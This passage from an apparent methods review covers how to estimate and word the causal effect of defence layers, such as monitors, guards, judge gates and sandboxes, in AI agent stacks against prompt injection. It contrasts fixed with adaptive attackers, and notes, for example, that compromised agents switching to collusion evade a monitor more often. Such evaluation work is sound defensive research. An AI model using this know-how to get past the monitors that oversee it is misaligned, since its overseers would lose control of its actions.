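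So it makes sense to talk about a layer's contribution beyond a single test if there is reason to expect the relevant part of the effect to stay the same. That reason may be a known mechanism, like the closed network, or similar results across many settings. An average from one benchmark doesn't show how the layer works or whether the effect holds in other settings.

### Attackers who respond to the layer

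Attackers can change the weights in the formula. In the deployment where 80% of attacks use one compromised agent and 20% use a colluding pair, 63.6% of attacks succeed without the monitor and 15.6% succeed with it. If the attackers learn about the monitor and all switch to collusion, the success rate with the monitor rises to 30%, even though they have no new attack and the monitor is no weaker.

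The attacks in a fixed test set stay the same whether the layer is on or off. An adaptive attacker studies the system and changes the attack, which means that the attack depends on the layer and is part of how the layer affects the outcome. The two kinds of test therefore estimate different effects:

Fixed attacks: Y(0, a) − Y(1, a)

Adaptive attacks: Y(0, A(0)) − Y(1, A(1))

Here Y is the attack success rate, and its first entry is 0 with the layer off and 1 with it on. The fixed attacks are a, while A(0) and A(1) are the attacks that an attacker would develop against the system without and with the layer. In a hypothetical test of a runtime guard, the rates might be:

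| | Guard off | Guard on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 40% | 4% | 36 points |
| Adaptive attacks | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

Both reductions are causal effects of the guard, but to measure the second, a team must let the attacker adapt in both conditions. Comparing 25% with 40%, the undefended rate for fixed attacks, would give a 15-point reduction that combines the guard's effect with the effect of giving the defended system a stronger attacker.

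Deep and colleagues' study, in which the attacker adapted separately to each set of defences, has the right design for this second effect.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), *AutoDojo* and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) report that many defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks protect much less well against attackers who adapt to them. However, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that attack success against its own defence stayed very low under adaptive attacks.

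A good result against an adaptive attacker may also mean that the attacker was weak. In one part of *AgentCanary*, a model rewrote direct injections after seeing how the agent had responded. This lowered the overall scores of ten of the twelve models tested, but unsafe outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 32.6% to 19.6%. A real attacker could have gone back to the original wording. A report of an adaptive effect is therefore incomplete without a description of what the attacker knew and how many attempts it had.

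*ORBIT* is between the two. Within a run, its compromised agent can try something else when the monitor blocks an action, but nobody rewrote the agent's instructions after seeing which runs had failed. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed templates probably make the defences look better than they are.

### The case for fixed attack sets

Fixed attacks still have advantages. When two defences face the same attacks, neither can look better because its attacker happened to find fewer effective attacks. The evaluator can also compare results attack by attack, and other teams can repeat the test.

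They are also much cheaper. A 50-task run of the *ORBIT* coding benchmark with the monitor cost about $41. At that price, testing all sixteen settings of a four-layer stack once would cost about $650. Twenty attack attempts at every task in every setting would cost about $13,000, not including the attacker's own model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* used only 40 cases in its adaptive comparison because running every attack on the full set was too expensive.

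Even a fair comparison of defences on a fixed set of attacks can rank them wrongly for a deployment. A defence tuned on well-known attacks may score higher than one that is harder to evade. Hiding some attacks from developers reduces this advantage, but doesn't test the defences against an attacker who studies the finished system.

Fixed attack sets are more reliable as regression tests, which check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. If an update to a runtime guard lets through attacks that the old version reliably blocked, the team has found a problem, even if the attacks are artificial. Passing the test shows only that the old attacks still fail. When an adaptive test finds a new attack that succeeds, the team can add it to the fixed set and check every later version against it.

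## When to write "associated with" and when to write "caused"

A team can describe the same two numbers as "the guard was associated with fewer successful attacks" or "the guard prevented attacks", but only the second wording gives an operator reason to expect more successful attacks without the guard. Medical researchers have argued about this choice of words for years, mainly over studies in which nobody controlled who received a treatment.

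### The dispute in medicine

JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, instructed authors to keep words such as "effect" for randomised trials and to describe all other results as associations or correlations. AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals* explains that trials are the exception because researchers treat the participants under controlled, closely monitored conditions. When journals use these words carefully, readers can also tell whether confounding might explain a result. Daw and Sacarny recognise this benefit in *Causation is not correlation*, though they criticise how journals apply the rule.

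Hernán (2018), however, argued in *The C-Word* that the rule makes researchers hide what they want to know. People who compare the heart disease rates of wine drinkers and non-drinkers usually want to find out whether wine changes the risk. If they can write only about an association, they can't state that question, and readers can't judge whether the methods suit it. Hernán expected explicit causal aims to reduce errors in the analysis and exaggeration in the conclusions.

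Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo argue in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* that claiming only an association also makes a paper harder for critics to challenge. A reviewer can hardly object that the two groups weren't comparable, because the association exists whether they were or not.

Most of the replies to Hernán accepted part of the argument. Ahern (2018), in *Start With the “C-Word,” Follow the Roadmap for Causal Inference*, agreed that researchers should name a causal aim, but also wanted them to follow a structured procedure. Others agreed about stating the aim but wanted observational findings reported in associational language, because journalists and the public might misread them. In a rejoinder, Hernán saw few substantial disagreements and stressed that a causal question must be separated from the procedure used to answer it. An author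 can then ask a causal question and admit that the data didn't answer it.

In 2024, Dahabreh and JAMA's editor in chief, Bibbins-Domingo, proposed that observational studies word their results in an "if-then" form: if certain assumptions hold, then a causal interpretation is tenable. In 2026, The BMJ published guidance by Labrecque and Kezios, *How and when to use causal and associational language*. Feeney, Islam and Kurth, in *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, summarise it as advising authors with a causal question to report a causal finding together with its assumptions instead of reporting only an association.

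### Does cautious wording make readers cautious?

The strict rule works only if readers treat "associated" as a warning, and there is evidence that many don't. *Causal and associational language in observational health research* examined 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals. "Associate" was the most common linking word in the abstracts, but in 44.5% of the articles the recommendations implied a stronger causal link than the sentences reporting the findings. More than half of the reviewers thought "association" implied at least some causality.

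*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* found that participants rated a study's design and analysis more highly when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plain causal language. They also thought the study supported policy recommendations at least as well, so the softer wording did not make them more cautious about acting on it.

A caution can also disappear when other people repeat the result. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2% of the statements in diabetes guidelines didn't match the causal strength of the studies they cited, and 34.9% of the recommendations didn't match the causal strength of the statements meant to support them. The study doesn't treat every jump in causal strength as a mistake.

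This makes "associated" a poor default for an author who hopes the word alone will prevent misuse, though it doesn't show that plain causal wording would lead to better decisions.

In agent papers, "contribution" is ambiguous in much the same way as the medical term "risk factor", which 59 of the 66 articles in the review *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* used. Some of those articles avoided explicit causal claims but discussed risk factors as targets for intervention. Similarly, a table of layer contributions may appear only to describe a test, but an operator who uses it to decide which layer to remove is reading it causally.

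### Why switches change the argument

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) describes causal reasoning as concerned with what would happen to an outcome if a particular exposure changed. An operator thinking of removing a judge gate has this kind of question. Medical researchers often can't answer such questions with a trial because of cost, ethics or time, but a team testing an agent can usually switch the gate off and rerun the same attacks.

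The strict rule is therefore easier to follow in software than in medicine. An author who has only compared products can often run the missing experiment, as Han did by changing the warning label in hermes. But some questions still depend on observation, such as how a competitor's closed system would behave without its sandbox, or how real attackers would have responded to a different gate.

Medicine has a useful method for such cases, called target trial emulation. The analyst describes the trial that would answer the question and tries to reproduce it with existing data. CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA* announced a reporting standard for these studies in September 2025. With a judge gate's logs, the target trial would run the same sessions with the gate off. Writing this down makes it clear that the logs don't show what the agent would have done after each blocked call.

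Switching a defence layer on and off is not enough to justify a causal claim, just as randomisation isn't. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo point out that editors would reject a simple causal conclusion from a randomised trial if many participants dropped out or if the researchers measured outcomes differently in the two groups. Agent tests have both problems. SafeAgents left twelve attack runs unscored, all in conditions where it was on, and a scoring judge may miss more harm when a prompt layer makes the agent write warnings.

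Some agent researchers already limit their causal wording. Jing used causal language only for the two steps that changed a single mechanism, and *MutMem* gives no efficacy estimate for one layer because it had no poison left to stop. Bounite and Iklassov warn that reproducible verdicts are "not necessarily attributable". They also write that the sandwich defence may have "effects too small to attribute", which is careful because it doesn't deny that the defence works.

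### What each design permits

The table's third column gives the assumption most likely to fail if someone reads the result as "the effect of the layer". The last column gives a sentence that either doesn't rely on that assumption or states it.

| Design | Quantity estimated | Assumption most likely to fail | A sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of products | Difference in outcomes between products with and without the layer | The products are otherwise alike | "Attacks succeeded in 12% of runs on hermes, which adds a warning label, and 45% on Claude Code, which doesn't." |
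| Log share | Share of decisions recorded for the layer | No other layer would have made the same decisions | "The judge gate made 3.1% of the stack's decisions." |
| Single deletion | Effect of removing the layer from one stack | The operator's way of removing it matches the test | "Removing the arbitrator and letting its inputs fail open made BARBICAN miss 673 more attacks." |
| Constant substitution | Effect of the layer's verdicts compared with a fixed verdict | A changed verdict doesn't alter later inputs | "Compared with a constant 'malicious' verdict, the arbitrator's verdicts released 12 more attacks." |
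| Cumulative addition | Effect of adding the layer to those already present | Another order would give a similar figure | "Adding the response check to the other two layers cut attack success from 23.4% to 8.7%." |
| Full factorial | The layer's effect with every combination of the others | Every combination works as its label describes | "The retrieval layer raised correct answers by 43.5 points alone and 14.8 behind the generation layer." |
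| Fractional factorial | The layer's average effect, mixed with some interactions | The omitted interactions are negligible | "If three-way interactions are zero, the guard cut attack success by 12 points on average." |
| Shapley split | The layer's average effect over all orders of addition | Every order deserves equal weight | "Averaged over all orders, adding the retrieval layer cut attack success by 9.3 points." |
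| Path split | The part of the layer's effect that passes through the agent's proposals | Nothing unmeasured affects both proposals and outcomes | "With the gate unaware of the warning, changes in the agent's proposals prevented 30 of 1,000 attacks." |

(The sentences for the fractional factorial and the path split use invented numbers.)

The product comparison and the log share justify only "associated with", because neither includes runs that differ only in the layer. For the other designs, a causal verb is acceptable if the sentence also states what the comparison held fixed or averaged over. For the path split, the sentence should also state the assumption about unmeasured factors, unless the team submitted saved proposals to both versions of the gate.

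### Three claims rewritten

Take the claim that "the sandbox contributes 60% of safety". Suppose an invented stack reduces attack success from 40% to 10%, or by 30 percentage points. The 60% could come from at least three different results:

| Source of the 60% | Sentence that the result supports |
|---|---|
| Log share | "The sandbox, running after the guard, made 60% of the blocks in the log." |
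| Single deletion | "Removing the sandbox from the full stack raised attack success from 10% to 28%." |
| Shapley split | "Averaged over all orders, adding the sandbox cut attack success by 18 of the stack's 30 points." |

The rewritten sentences don't mention safety as a whole, because the test measured only certain attacks. Each one also leads an operator to expect a different result. In He's three-layer experiment, the retrieval layer's Shapley value is 59% of the reduction in attack success. Removing that layer from the full stack would undo only 29% of the reduction, while adding it to the undefended system achieves 85% of it.

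*Agent-Sentry* concludes from the judge gate's small share of decisions that performance "depends primarily on the structural layers". This wording could suggest that the gate is weak. The results support a fuller statement: "The first two layers made 96.9% of the decisions. They blocked 96.3% of attacks without the gate, excluding runs they couldn't decide, and the gate blocked 95.4% without them."

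The third claim is that an ablation isolates the contribution of each layer. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* reports that Demirol and Aydogan (2026) describe their component ablation this way. It also reports finding no statement in their paper of where a deleted layer's inputs go, although the measured effect depends on this. A supported sentence would therefore leave two blanks for them to fill in: "With the other layers on, removing this layer and sending its inputs to ... reduced detection by ... points."

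### Calling an effect an association

Authors can also claim too little. In the 1990s, the Moving to Opportunity trial tested housing vouchers that encouraged families to move to higher-income neighbourhoods. A later study linked the trial to hospital records and found signs that the vouchers reduced hospital stays for younger children. Its title called this an "association". Daw and Sacarny blame journal rules that restrict causal language in later analyses of randomised trials. They object that the word makes strong evidence look like evidence from an ordinary observational study.

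The same thing would happen if all of Han's results were reported with "associated with". The sentence "Warning labels were associated with fewer successful attacks" would describe both the comparison of three different agents and the experiment that changed only the label in hermes. A developer deciding whether to add a label needs to know which result came from the experiment.

A small experiment can still estimate a causal effect, so a small sample is not a reason to write "associated with". Han's label experiment estimated a causal effect imprecisely, and its wide interval shows that uncertainty. "Associated with" would suggest a different problem, that something other than the label may have changed.

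A narrow result can be causal too. Singh and Srinivasa's twelve runs on the delivery service covered only one attack task, so a sentence about them should name the task, but it can still use "caused".

Causal wording is especially well justified in BARBICAN. The control run reproduced the gateway's recorded evaluation on every prompt, and the later runs used the same 25,000 prompts with the arbitrator on and off, so each prompt served as its own comparison. The fail-open deletion caused the 674 changed decisions, and writing that they were "associated with" it would confuse readers.

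### What a report needs to state

Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo organise their proposal around six questions, which they say can also help with randomised trials. Adapted to a defence layer, they give the following list:

- Causal question: which layer someone might switch on or off, in which system, and for what decision.
- Quantity: the two settings compared, the state of every other layer, the attacks and outcome covered, and whether the effect is a difference or a ratio.
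- Design: everything that changes with the switch, where a deleted layer's inputs go, and whether attackers could adapt in both conditions.
- Assumptions: for example, that runs don't affect one another, that the scorer is equally accurate in both conditions, or that certain interactions are negligible.
- Data and calculation: counts for every setting, including benign tasks and unscored runs, and an interval that allows for repeated use of the same cases.
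- Interpretation: whether the assumptions are believable here, and how the conclusion would change if they failed.

Researchers who study AI agents have suggested additions to such a list. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* proposes three reporting requirements for ablations, and Bounite and Iklassov propose a card that records the seeds, the ordering keys and a hash of the test code.

Some assumptions can be tested. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo mention, for example, the negative control, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. A team testing a network sandbox could include attacks that only try to make the agent give the user false information. If the success rate of these attacks changes by more than chance would explain when the sandbox is switched on, something else probably changed too.

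The report should also say which comparisons the team chose before seeing the results. Daw and Sacarny ask for this in later analyses of trials because testing many outcomes produces some false positives. A study of several defences, models and kinds of attack has the same problem. Readers can't judge a striking result without knowing how many other results the team examined.

The wording of the claim also determines which details the test needs to vary. Bounite and Iklassov treat the order in which tools are listed as irrelevant to a claim about an agent with a given set of tools, but as part of the system when the claim is about a deployment that fixes the order. A team that always lists its tools in the same order should therefore report the defence layer's effect for that order. To make a claim about the agent in general, it needs results from several orders.
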